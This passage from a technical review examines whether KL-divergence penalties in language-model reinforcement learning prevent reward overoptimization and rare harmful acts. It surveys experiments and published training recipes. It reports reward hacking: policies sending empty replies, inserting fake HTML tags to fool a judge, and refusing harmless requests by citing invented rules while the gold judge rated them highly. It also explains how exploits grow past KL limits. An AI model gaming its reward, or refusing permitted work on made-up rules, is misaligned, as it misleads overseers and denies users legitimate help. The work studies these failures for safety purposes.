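The researchers also ran an experiment with the pretrained version of Mixtral 8x7B, an open language model. They gave it the beginning of a conversation between a teacher and a student. An agent wrote the teacher's lines, and Mixtral wrote the student's. After each student reply, a small classifier scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as a reward. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

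Mixtral was also the reference policy. At first, the researchers gave the agent a fixed penalty per token. The agent ignored a low penalty once it found a strategy with a high enough reward, and it never learned anything under a high one. They therefore built a network that could not exceed a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation. They ran three experiments with 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it learned to earn much less reward than the others.

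The agents learned to send empty replies. When the teacher is silent, the student often is too, and the classifier gives an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Empty replies are also short, so the agent can collect many of these scores before the conversation runs out of tokens. With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. A budget of 10 nats was too small for that change, and the agent sent empty replies less reliably.

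GPT-3.5 then compared pairs of conversations. The table shows how often it preferred the less optimized one, with margins of error between 2 and 5 points.

| Comparison | Less optimized one judged better | Less optimized one judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent against Mixtral | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent against Mixtral | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 82.3% | 85.7% |

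Cohen and colleagues argue that the agents' behavior differed more from real people's than from Mixtral's. They doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations (the ratio for 10 nats) has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing when a student says things like "I didn't want to bother you."

This is a plausible guess, but nobody has measured how often such transcripts occur. Web text also includes blank templates and badly copied dialogues, so Mixtral's tendency to continue an empty conversation may come partly from its training data rather than from uncertainty about what people would do.

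The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that an agent can steer an imitator into simple behavior that people would rarely show, with a modest increase in KL. It does not confirm that policies with nearly the maximum reward are simple in general, which the theory also requires. Silence is simple, but its simplicity does not come from earning the most reward under this scoring rule. Cohen and colleagues say that both Mixtral and their training method are too weak to show the predicted failure in full, and a silent teacher is a bad result but not a dangerous one.

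### Total KL matters more than KL per token

The researchers also doubled the length of the conversations without changing the total KL budget. This halved the average KL per token, which might be expected to make the agents act more like Mixtral. But agents with a budget of 10 nats were silent about as often as before, and those with 20 nats were silent more often.

This is because the agent incurs a large KL penalty when it starts a pattern, but very little once Mixtral, the reference model, gives a high probability to continuing it. Suppose the reference model gives a first silence a probability of 1 in 1,000, a second 1 in 10, a third 1 in 2, and each later one 99.9 percent. The first three silences add 6.9, 2.3 and 0.7 nats to the penalty, and the next 97 add about 0.1 nats in total.

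| Number of silences in a row | Total KL (nats) | Average KL per silence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.9 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 10.9 | 0.011 |

If a developer watched only the average KL per token, the policy would seem to get closer to the reference as the conversations got longer, even though the teacher never spoke. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to track total KL. With a per-token allowance, the total allowance grows with the length of the task, and an agent on a long task could use it all on one change of behavior.

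Readers suggested comparing texts at several scales, so that a conversation has to look normal in summary as well as token by token. This helps only if the comparison uses new information. Summarizing two sets of texts can never increase the KL between them, so if the agent's conversations are within 10 nats of Mixtral's, their summaries are too. A separate model trained on summaries of real conversations might do better, because it could give "the teacher never spoke" a much lower probability than Mixtral does.

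### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the imitator with a pessimistic one, which Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda introduced in an earlier paper. It keeps only the hypotheses that are reasonably likely given the data, and it gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns, instead of the average. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks a human for help.

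Suppose two hypotheses about a company's employees are equally likely. Under hypothesis A, employees who get a refund request never delete the customer's records. Under hypothesis B, they delete the records 10 percent of the time.

| Action | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B | Bayesian imitator | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the refund | 70% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| Refuse it | 30% | 40% | 35% | 30% |
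| Delete the records | 0% | 10% | 5% | 0% |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | 20% |

If A is true, a policy that always deletes the records has a KL divergence of only ln 20, or about 3 nats, from the Bayesian imitator, but an infinite KL divergence from the pessimistic imitator.

The pessimistic imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any of the hypotheses it keeps assigns. If the true description of the demonstrators is among those hypotheses, this probability is never higher than the true one, so a policy's KL from the imitator is at least as large as its KL from the demonstrators. Any policy within a given KL limit of the imitator is therefore within that limit of the demonstrators, and can never do something they would never do.

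To make it very likely that the true hypothesis always stays on the list, the designers have to set a threshold that depends on that hypothesis's starting weight. If human behavior takes a long program to describe, that weight is tiny, so the imitator has to keep a huge number of hypotheses and may ask for help very often.

The earlier paper does prove that requests become rarer, because the cubes of their probabilities have a finite sum over unlimited time, but the agent could still make many requests. If the probability of a request fell as 1 divided by the square root of the number of steps, the agent would ask about 200 times in its first 10,000 steps and would never stop asking.

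Nobody knows how to build the pessimistic imitator, because it is impossible to compute exactly. A group of separately trained models could approximate its list of hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on this where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless there is strong reason to think the group covers all the important possibilities. They also acknowledge that staying close to people may limit superhuman performance. The paper gives no examples of what the imitator's questions would look like for a task no person has done.

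*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) proposes a remedy that changes the agent's beliefs about reward. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes it could also receive a very large negative reward. After a long run of high rewards, it becomes wary of novel schemes because it has a lot to lose. It also hands control to a trusted mentor when necessary. Open-mindedness makes this agent more cautious, whereas it makes a Bayesian imitator a weak constraint in new situations.

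The pessimistic imitator would be only as safe as its demonstrators. If they are a sample of everyone who writes on the web, some of them commit fraud or write stories about it. The guarantee rules out only acts that no demonstrator would ever commit, and a modest KL budget could still let a policy often commit an act that demonstrators commit very rarely.

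## What happens to true quality as the KL budget grows?

As a policy moves away from its reference, its true reward usually rises at first, then levels off and falls, while the proxy reward keeps rising. The theorems so far don't determine where the fall begins, so researchers have looked for that point by experiment.

### The gold-model experiments

Finding the turning point requires judging the policy's answers repeatedly during training, and human judges are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead treated the score of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, as the true reward. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the gold model's choices between pairs of answers. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model against each proxy, using either best-of-n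 or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score as the KL grew.

The gold score rose and then fell under both methods. Write d for the square root of the KL from the starting policy, and set the starting policy's average score to 0. Two simple formulas fit the results:

best-of-n: R = d (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R = d (a − b ln d)

The constant a sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and b sets how strongly the proxy's errors then reduce it. Both constants differ between the two methods. The table uses invented values (a = 1 and b = 0.25 for best-of-n, a = 0.8 and b = 0.4 for reinforcement learning) to show the shapes of the curves.

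| KL (nats) | True reward, best-of-n | True reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 1.08 |
| 16 | 0 | 0.98 |
| 25 | −1.25 | 0.78 |

Under the first formula, the policy's quality falls back to its starting level at four times the KL where it peaks. Under the second, it does so at about 7.4 times the KL where it peaks.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. When they then ran best-of-60,000, or about 10 nats, the formula predicted the new results well. They trust the reinforcement learning formula less at very small KL, where its slope becomes infinite.

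Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same point on its curve. Some of its changes to the policy are unrelated to the reward, and these add to the KL without raising the proxy or gold score. When the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike. They concluded that KL is a poor measure for comparing how hard different methods have optimized, so a "safe" KL measured with best-of-n can't simply be applied to reinforcement learning.

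### Why the true reward falls

Errors that are independent of quality cannot explain the fall if they are normally distributed. In the earlier example, such errors accounted for four fifths of the gain in score, but the true reward still rose. Gao and colleagues make the same calculation and conclude that some other kind of error must be involved. They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep giving higher scores to longer answers well after extra length has stopped helping.

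True quality fell less with larger proxy reward models. In reinforcement learning, a was the same for proxies of every size, while b shrank smoothly as the proxy grew, so a larger proxy delays the fall without speeding up the first gains. More training data also helped, but proxies of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

A larger policy did not exploit the proxy more. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started out better and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This mildly supports the safety argument, but the evidence comes from two sizes of model from the GPT-3 era. The researchers thought neither could deliberately manipulate a reward model, and they warned that their formulas might break down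 for models that can.

Gao and colleagues also considered developers who collect fresh labels and retrain the proxy k times during training, with each round covering an equal share of the distance d. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the true reward gains an extra b × d × ln k. The same curve repeats k times, so the peak moves to k times the distance, or k² times the KL. The gain cannot keep growing forever, and they expected the formula to fail once the steps became short enough. But it gives a reason why a policy can move far from its original reference without getting worse, provided that people keep labeling its new answers.

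The same problem appears in direct alignment methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which train the policy on people's choices without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers to those in the dataset. The formula for reinforcement learning also fit these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL.

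They also found that models with a small KL budget relied more on simple features such as length. Adding a correction for length to the training objective did not reduce overoptimization and may have made it worse. So a tight budget limits how much a policy can change, but the changes it does make may be the crudest ways of raising its score.

### How much KL the data can justify

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proposes one, in which the gain in true reward grows roughly as √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget.

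The derivation assumes that the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Under this assumption, the gain has two upper bounds.

The first comes from the KL budget. The reference policy picks answers without knowing their rewards. For any t > 0, a standard inequality limits the gain of a policy K nats from the reference to K/t + tσ²/2. Minimizing this over t gives σ√(2K), the limit used earlier for normally distributed rewards.

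The second ceiling comes from the data. M comparisons cover at most 2M different answers and give no information about any others, so choosing an answer outside the data brings no gain on average. At best, the policy can pick the top answer among those that appear in the data and suit the prompt. If a share p of answers suits any given prompt, there are about 2pM of these, and the best of m normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 ln m) above the mean. The ceiling is therefore σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

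The two ceilings have the same form, except that one has ln(1 + 2pM) where the other has K. KL beyond ln(1 + 2pM) nats cannot raise the limit on true reward.

| Comparisons (M) | Useful KL if every answer suits every prompt | Useful KL if 1 in 100 does |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 7.1 nats | 2.6 nats |
| 6,000 | 9.4 nats | 4.8 nats |
| 60,000 | 11.7 nats | 7.1 nats |
| 600,000 | 14.0 nats | 9.4 nats |

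Ten times as much data justifies only 2.3 more nats of KL. These figures are upper limits, and the method that the paper proves will work reaches about half of them. It compares every pair among √(2M) answers, where M is the number of comparisons, so 60,000 comparisons give about 6 nats instead of 12.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The researchers trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n or reweighting the reference policy's samples could reach. A curve in √(ln M), fitted to ten proxies in each setting, accounted for 97 to 99 percent of the variation with noise-free labels and about 95 to 96 percent when random noise changed a third of the labels.

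Growth in proportion to M or √M fit far worse. But ln M fit almost as well as √(ln M), with 99.0 percent against 99.2 for the smallest proxy, and slightly better on that proxy when labels were noisy. The data establish that returns diminish very quickly, but not the exact formula. Each prompt had 300 comparisons, and M grew by adding prompts, from two in the smallest dataset to 1,000 in the largest. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons.

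The theory explains why gains stop, but not why quality falls afterwards. The proof assumes that the proxy scores each answer at its expected true reward given the data, and optimizing such a proxy harder never lowers average true reward. Real proxies, however, make confident mistakes about unfamiliar answers. The experiments also trained no policies, so the rule has not been tested with reinforcement learning.

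The rule sets the KL budget for the best average quality, and that budget can be far too loose to prevent extreme actions. If every answer suited every prompt, the rule would allow 10 nats for a dataset of about 11,000 comparisons. As an earlier section showed, 10 nats is enough to raise the probability of an event from one in a million to 76 percent.

### Does the penalty itself help?

Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning with no KL penalty because it did not seem to help. When they varied the penalty's weight, the true reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from the reference. A heavier penalty made the policy settle earlier and closer to the reference, much like stopping an unpenalized run early. At the same KL, the penalized policies earned more proxy reward but no more true reward. The researchers cautioned that this result might depend heavily on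 training settings.

The PPO algorithm they used also limits how far each update can move the policy from its own recent version. This slowed the growth of KL from the starting policy and seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty did, though they did not know why.

Lambert's textbook claims that a larger KL penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL. Gao's experiments are evidence against this, but they do support the weaker claim that a larger penalty leaves the policy at a smaller KL, and so further from the point where true quality starts to fall.

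*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, March 2026) also found little benefit from a KL penalty. The researchers trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to get high scores from a judge, a language model that rates answers from 0 to 9. They had trained the judge to copy the scores of gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model that served as the gold standard. Reward hacking was similar with no penalty and with penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1.

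All of those penalties were light, however. The training algorithm, GRPO, rescales the scores of each group of answers to a standard deviation of 1, so even at the heaviest weight, scoring one standard deviation above the group's average can offset 10 nats of KL. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about heavier penalties, and it used only one judge and one starting model.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, got more benefit from the KL penalty, and more still from gradient regularization. They suspected that many reward hacks are narrow peaks in the reward, which a small change to the network would lose. Gradient regularization penalizes steepness in the reward around the network's current settings. This steers training towards broad plateaus, where they expect the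 proxy to be more accurate.

The table shows results for Qwen 2.5 models. In the first two rows, the score came from a learned reward model, and the figures are how often GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the policy's answer to a reference answer. The other rows show accuracy on school math problems, where the score came from either a fixed rule or another language model as judge.

| Task and policy size (parameters) | Before reinforcement learning | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
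|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Instructions, 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Math, rule, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Math, rule, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Math, judge, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Math, judge, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The KL penalty helped most where the policy could exploit its scorer. In the last row, the unpenalized policy ended up almost always wrong, while the penalized one improved on its starting point. In the smaller judge run, the policy learned to write extra brackets and made-up HTML tags that confused the judge. The fixed rule was much harder to exploit, and under it the penalty didn't help the larger model and limited the smaller one's improvement.

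Tuning may explain part of the disagreement with Liu's team. For the instruction tasks, Ackermann and colleagues tuned each method's strength at each model size and used win rate to decide when to stop each run. Developers can do the same only if they have some measure of true quality.

Ackermann's team also tested reference resets, which periodically replace the reference policy in the KL penalty with the current policy. On a summarization task judged by a gold model, resets raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter model from 62 to 78 percent. In theory, training with i resets has the same optimum as a single run with the penalty weight divided by i. In practice, no single weight matched the resets, so two policies at a similar KL can differ in true reward depending on how they were trained. This contradicts Gao's finding that only the KL distance matters.

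These results are awkward for the safety argument. Gradient regularization improves quality without limiting KL, and each reset weakens the limit. A developer who cares about average quality has good reason to prefer either method to a fixed penalty, but would then lose whatever protection came from staying close to the reference. Ackermann's team warn that a proxy may also have broad plateaus of wrong answers, and that their method could steer a policy onto one.

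### Stopping at the right strength

If the true reward has a single peak, a developer can try to stop optimizing there. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that the average true reward under best-of-n has at most one turning point as n grows. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

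Their proof replaces each answer's proxy score with its rank u, as in the earlier calculation of best-of-n's KL. Increasing n moves probability from answers ranked below e^(−1/n) to those ranked above it. At n = 100, the dividing line is the 99th percentile. At the best n, the true reward gained above the line equals the true reward lost below it. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds this n from a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores.

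For example, suppose an answer's true reward equals its rank, except that the top 1 percent are hacks worth nothing.

| n | Average true reward | Chance of choosing a hack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 1% |
| 10 | 0.81 | 10% |
| 50 | 0.59 | 39% |
| 100 | 0.36 | 63% |
| 500 | 0.01 | 99% |

Average true quality is highest at n = 9 or 10, so a tuned selector would stop there. At that point, hacks are already nearly ten times as common as in the reference policy's own answers. The higher average justifies this if the hacks are merely useless, but comes nowhere near justifying it if they are dangerous. Tuning can't account for the danger unless the true scores reflect it.

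Khalaf and colleagues also hedge with soft best-of-n, which selects answers less greedily, and use HedgeTune to set how strongly it favors higher scores. In one test, they made the proxy misleading for the top 5 percent of 60,000 answers. From about n = 50, soft best-of-n at the tuned strength earned about 10 percent more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. When a proxy always conflicted with the true reward, the best setting ignored the proxy and sampled from the reference policy.

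Best-of-Poisson, a further variant, draws a random number of answers, μ + 1 on average, and keeps the best. Its results are almost identical to those of an exponential tilt applied to ranks. Because it uses ranks, it makes no answer more than μ + 1 times as likely, whereas a tilt on raw scores has no such cap.

### Marking down unfamiliar answers

Another option is to lower the scores of answers that look unlike the reference policy's usual ones. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026), a small network learns to reproduce the reward model's internal features for answers that the reference policy typically writes. Its error is larger on unusual answers, so the error indicates how unfamiliar an answer is. The method subtracts a multiple of this error from the reward before the usual best-of-n selection.

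Yu and colleagues tested this with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and up to 512 answers per question (n). Each cell below gives the highest accuracy at any n, then the accuracy at n = 512. The small network was trained only on answers to questions from GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

| Test | Reward model alone | Familiarity alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school math) | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
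| MATH-500 (harder math) | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

With the reward model alone, accuracy fell as n grew, almost to zero on BigBench-Hard. The combined score prevented most of the fall on school math. On the two harder tests, ignoring the reward model entirely and choosing the most familiar-looking answer worked best.

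In one example, the model gave a long, orderly but wrong answer when asked for the difference between two people's loads of laundry. The reward model ranked this answer first out of 1,000, but the penalty moved it down to 996th.

The small network has to reproduce the reward model's features well, but it can be too accurate. A more powerful version with about half the error led to slightly worse choices, apparently because it had also learned to reproduce the features of unusual answers. Yu and colleagues also found that a network trained to reproduce random features instead was much less useful.

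This method is better suited than a KL budget to preventing extreme actions because it judges each answer separately, while a KL budget limits only an average over all answers. But the amount it subtracts is finite, so an answer with a high enough proxy reward can still score highest. A harmful answer can also look familiar, as in the earlier example of an employee who steals customer data through a series of ordinary steps. Yu and colleagues measured only average accuracy and left safety tasks for future work.

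### Rare disasters barely move an average

Suppose a trained policy gives a disastrous answer once in 10,000 tries, and the gold model scores that answer 10 standard deviations below the average. That lowers the policy's average score by 0.001 standard deviations, far too little to notice on any of the curves above. To lower the average by 0.1, the answer's score would have to be 1,000 standard deviations below it, which is hardly plausible for a model trained on people's choices between ordinary answers.

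A sample of answers may also miss the disaster, as with the rare exploits in earlier sections. Khalaf's tuning has this weakness because it learns only from sampled answers.

The gold model can also be wrong. Liu and colleagues trained some policies with judges that reason at length before scoring, and the policies' scores from the gold model, gpt-oss-120b, kept rising. But when the researchers read the answers, they found that the policies had learned to refuse harmless requests, cite an invented rule against them, and add a note praising the refusal. One refused to write a 350-word essay on good habits, and gpt-oss-120b judged the refusal correct.

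The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which judges a public benchmark. In creative writing, one of these 8-billion-parameter policies scored about 90 percent, ahead of Gemini 2.5. A curve of either judge's scores would have shown steady progress.

Gao and colleagues also acknowledged that a very small but well-aimed change could substantially alter a policy's behavior within a small KL budget. Their curves show what training usually does with a given amount of KL, so they may not reflect rare exploits. Every experiment in this section scored single answers and gave the policy no tools that could do lasting damage.

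The curves are still useful for setting an upper limit on the KL budget. Past the peak, more KL makes the average answer worse, so there is no benefit to offset the added risk. Before the peak, the curves don't show how often rare acts occur, so a tester has to count them directly. To be 95 percent confident that a policy does something less than once in a million tries, the tester needs about three million tries in which it never happens.

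## How much of the KL constraint survives in current reinforcement learning?

Very little of the KL constraint survives in the published recipes for models that reason at length or use tools. Some developers have removed the KL penalty. Others give it so little weight that the reward for one correct answer can offset the penalty for a thousand nats of divergence or more. Training still restrains the policy, mostly by limiting how far it moves in each update, but this doesn't limit how far it ends up from the pretrained model.

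### Why developers dropped the penalty

The change began with tasks that a program can check, either by comparing the model's final answer to a math problem with the known one or by running tests on its code. One of the original reasons for the KL penalty was to keep the policy near the kinds of text that a learned reward model scores reliably, and that reason is weaker when a program checks the result. Lambert argues in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, the tenth lecture of the course, that checkable rewards are much harder to overoptimize, so the penalty matters less.

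The penalty also slows learning. A model learns to reason by writing long chains of intermediate steps, which a freshly pretrained model rarely does, so the penalty works against the change that training is meant to produce. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report from NVIDIA, mentions several teams that dropped it for this reason. Subtracting the penalty from the reward also discourages long answers. *ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that many reasoning recipes avoid this by adding the penalty to the loss instead.

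Training agents to use tools also makes engineers worry more about the gap between the model and the version that produced its training text than about the gap between the model and its starting point. Developers often generate text with one piece of software and compute updates with another, and the two give slightly different probabilities to the same token. Some tasks also last so long that training has already changed the model by the time they end. In both cases, the model learns from text that doesn't quite match its current behavior, and training can collapse.

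In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained models of 2 to 27 billion parameters to complete tasks by typing commands into a terminal. According to Lambert, a member of the team, training was stable when tasks took fewer than five turns and became less stable past ten. A small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the team set the penalty coefficient β to zero.

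Checkable rewards still contain errors. The Tmax team used one language model to write 14,601 tasks with tests and another to review them. The reviewer judged that 76 percent of the tasks had tests too weak to ensure a correct solution, and that a further 11 percent exposed the answer. The team then repaired most of the faulty tasks and dropped the rest. A 9-billion-parameter model solved 65.6 percent of benchmark tasks after training on the revised set, compared with 59.8 percent when trained on the original tasks. One model's ratings are a rough measure, but the gain suggests that many of the faults were real.

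### Published settings

The table below gives the penalty weight β and the reference policy in nine recipes. The third column shows how much reward a policy would lose by always giving an answer that the reference gives one time in a million. This loss is β times the KL divergence of 13.8 nats. A correct answer to a checkable problem typically earns a reward of 1.

The first row, from *REBEL* (2024), shows the earlier kind of training, in which a learned reward model scored summaries. The GLM models come from the Chinese company Z.ai, the Kimi models from Moonshot AI, and OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI. The settings for DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.5, OLMo 3 and Kimi come from other researchers' accounts. The GLM-5 row comes from *GLM-5* (2026), and the last row comes from *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026), which trains a model on logic problems with rewards from formal verification.

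| Recipe | KL weight β | Loss for always giving a one-in-a-million answer | Reference policy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization, 2024 | 0.05 | 0.69 | The model before reinforcement learning | *REBEL* |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.001 | 0.014 | Updated during training | Huang and colleagues |
| NVIDIA's prolonged training (ProRL) | 0.0001 | 0.0014 | A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, then later copies of the policy | *Scaling Up RL* |
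| GLM-4.5, rule-based rewards | No penalty | 0 | None | Ackermann and colleagues |
| OLMo 3, rule-based rewards | No penalty | 0 | None | Ackermann and colleagues |
| GLM-5, reasoning stage | No penalty | 0 | None | *GLM-5* |
| Kimi K2 to K3 | No penalty | 0 | None | Lambert |
| Tmax | 0 | 0 | None | Ivison and colleagues |
| Logic with formal verification | Penalty kept | Depends on β | Fixed | *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* |

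Even the 2024 setting protected only weakly against a large error in the reward, since an extra 0.7 of reward would outweigh the penalty. At the later settings, the penalty for a rare answer is negligible compared with the reward for a correct one.

The GLM-5 team removed the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement". The model then goes through more reinforcement learning, on agent tasks and on general conversation. The general stage relies partly on learned reward models, which the team describes as more open to reward hacking than its other rewards. Because each new stage tends to erode earlier skills, a last stage trains the model to match checkpoints from the previous stages. This matching resembles a KL penalty, but it pulls the model towards versions already fine-tuned or trained with rewards, not towards the pretrained one.

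The table has no row for a flagship model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Their safety reports describe training in general terms, and none of the companies appears to have published the penalty weight or reference policy of a current model, so outsiders cannot check whether training keeps these models near their reference policies. OpenAI gave more detail about InstructGPT in 2022. According to Lambert, InstructGPT's objective included a term that kept rewarding the model for predicting pretraining text, because reinforcement learning had lowered its scores on standard language tests.

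### Moving the reference

NVIDIA's researchers kept the KL penalty but updated the reference model during training. They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, and found that with this starting point a small penalty helped keep training stable and the model's answers varied. But as training went on, the penalty could come to dominate the loss, and the updates shrank. So they periodically copied the current policy into the reference, which returned the measured KL to zero. Each time, they also restarted the optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes.

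The researchers reset the reference when scores on held-out problems fell sharply or stopped improving. Scores fell near the end of the first run and started to rise again after a reset. Later runs included two more resets, along with changes to the data, the reward and the number of attempts per problem. The final model beat its starting point by 14.7 percent on math, 13.9 percent on coding and 54.8 percent on logic puzzles. Resetting is a sensible way to get these gains, but afterward the KL penalty no longer discourages anything the previous run changed, including any bad behavior it introduced.

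*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) updates the reference more gradually, setting it to a moving average of the policy's past versions. Because the reference follows the policy, it never keeps the policy near a fixed starting point.

*Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) analyzes training that resets the reference to the best policy after each round and keeps β the same. Each round multiplies the probability of an answer, including a rare exploit, by exp(r/β) again.

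The earlier example had ordinary answers (reward 0, 90 percent), good answers (reward 1, almost 10 percent) and an exploit with a probability of one in a million under the original reference. Here the exploit's reward is 3 and β is 0.5, a setting at which the penalty worked well in a single round.

| Round | KL from this round's reference (nats) | KL from the original reference (nats) | Chance of the exploit |
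|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.025% |
| 2 | 0.44 | 1.8 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 1.6 | 8.6 | 61% |
| 4 | 0.43 | 13.6 | 99% |

The KL figures for the four rounds add up to only 2.9 nats, but the final policy is 13.6 nats from the initial policy. A developer who watched only the KL from the current reference would see nothing unusual in the fourth round, when the policy gives the exploit almost every time.

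### When a penalty still allows collapse

In long runs, models often solve more of their training problems over time but fewer new ones. Huang and colleagues tested whether a KL penalty could stop this decline. They trained a 7-billion-parameter math model without a penalty until its score on a set of competition problems peaked. They then used the checkpoint from that peak as the reference and continued training at several penalty weights.

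Without a KL penalty, the score fell at once. Penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 only delayed the fall. A weight of 1 prevented it, but the model also stopped improving. When the researchers instead used the base model, from before reinforcement learning, as the reference, performance deteriorated rapidly. They report this only briefly, but it is a problem for the safety argument, which needs a reference close to the pretrained model, because a developer who sees this result will choose the later reference.

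To find out why the penalty failed, the researchers measured the KL divergence in both directions after 100 further training steps. A heavier penalty greatly reduced KL(policy‖reference), the direction it penalizes, but reduced KL(reference‖policy) much less. They conclude that the policy had collapsed onto a narrow set of "shortcut" answers that the reference model already gave some of the time.

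Suppose a shortcut makes up 5 percent of the reference model's answers. A policy that always takes it has a KL divergence from the reference of ln 20, or about 3 nats, so the penalty at β = 0.1 is only 0.3 points of reward. If the KL were computed in the other direction, it would be infinite, because the policy never gives the other 95 percent of the reference's answers.

The evidence for shortcuts is indirect because it comes from the two divergences, not from a list of the answers the model fell back on. Also, the failure was a loss of accuracy on new math problems, and the reward correctly identified right answers. But the mechanism applies to harmful acts too, as the earlier blackmail example showed.

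Huang and colleagues propose a remedy that drops the KL penalty. Each group of attempts at a problem includes one correct answer written by the reference model, and training optimizes a blend of the policy and the reference model. This kept scores rising for longer. However, the method supplies good answers without penalizing new ones, so it doesn't protect against extreme actions.

### How small amounts of KL add up

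A small average divergence of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 100 nats over 10,000 tokens. Making a one-in-a-million act certain takes 13.8 nats, which would accumulate in about 1,400 tokens. Tmax allows up to 65,536 tokens per attempt, which at the same rate would be about 655 nats. Most of this divergence may go into harmless changes of wording, but a developer can't tell from the total how much of it does.

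A KL penalty does not keep a model from extreme actions if its weight β is small. At β = 0.001, a KL divergence of 100 nats lowers the reward by only 0.1, a tenth of the reward for a correct answer.

Divergence also accumulates over stages of training. Suppose each of five stages caps the probability ratio at e¹⁰, or about 22,000, relative to the stage before. Together they cap the ratio to the original reference at e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. For an act with a reference probability of one in a trillion, the limit is 0.0000022 percent after the first stage and 0.05 percent after the second, and by the third the caps allow any probability.

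KL limits don't combine even this well, because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality. A first stage can raise the probability of the same act from one in a trillion to 1 percent at a KL of only 0.22 nats, since the policy still behaves normally 99 percent of the time. A second stage can raise it from 1 percent to 100 percent at 4.6 nats. Both stages stay within a limit of 5 nats, but making the whole change in a single stage would take 27.6 nats.

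### Restraints that remain without a penalty

#### Clipped updates

Most of these recipes clip their updates. For each token, the algorithm divides the probability under the updated model by the probability under the version that generated the text. Once this ratio leaves a set range, training stops rewarding further movement in that direction. The range is 0.8 to 1.28 for GLM-5 and 0.8 to 1.4 for NVIDIA's recipe.

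Colletti and Holzinger (2026) prove in *KLip-PPO* that clipping has exactly the same effect on training as a KL penalty between successive policies, with a separate weight for each sample. The two methods gave indistinguishable results on five simulated control tasks, but the researchers did not test language models. The penalty's reference resets with every batch, so if a token's probability rose by 28 percent per batch, it could go from one in a million to near certainty in about 56 batches.

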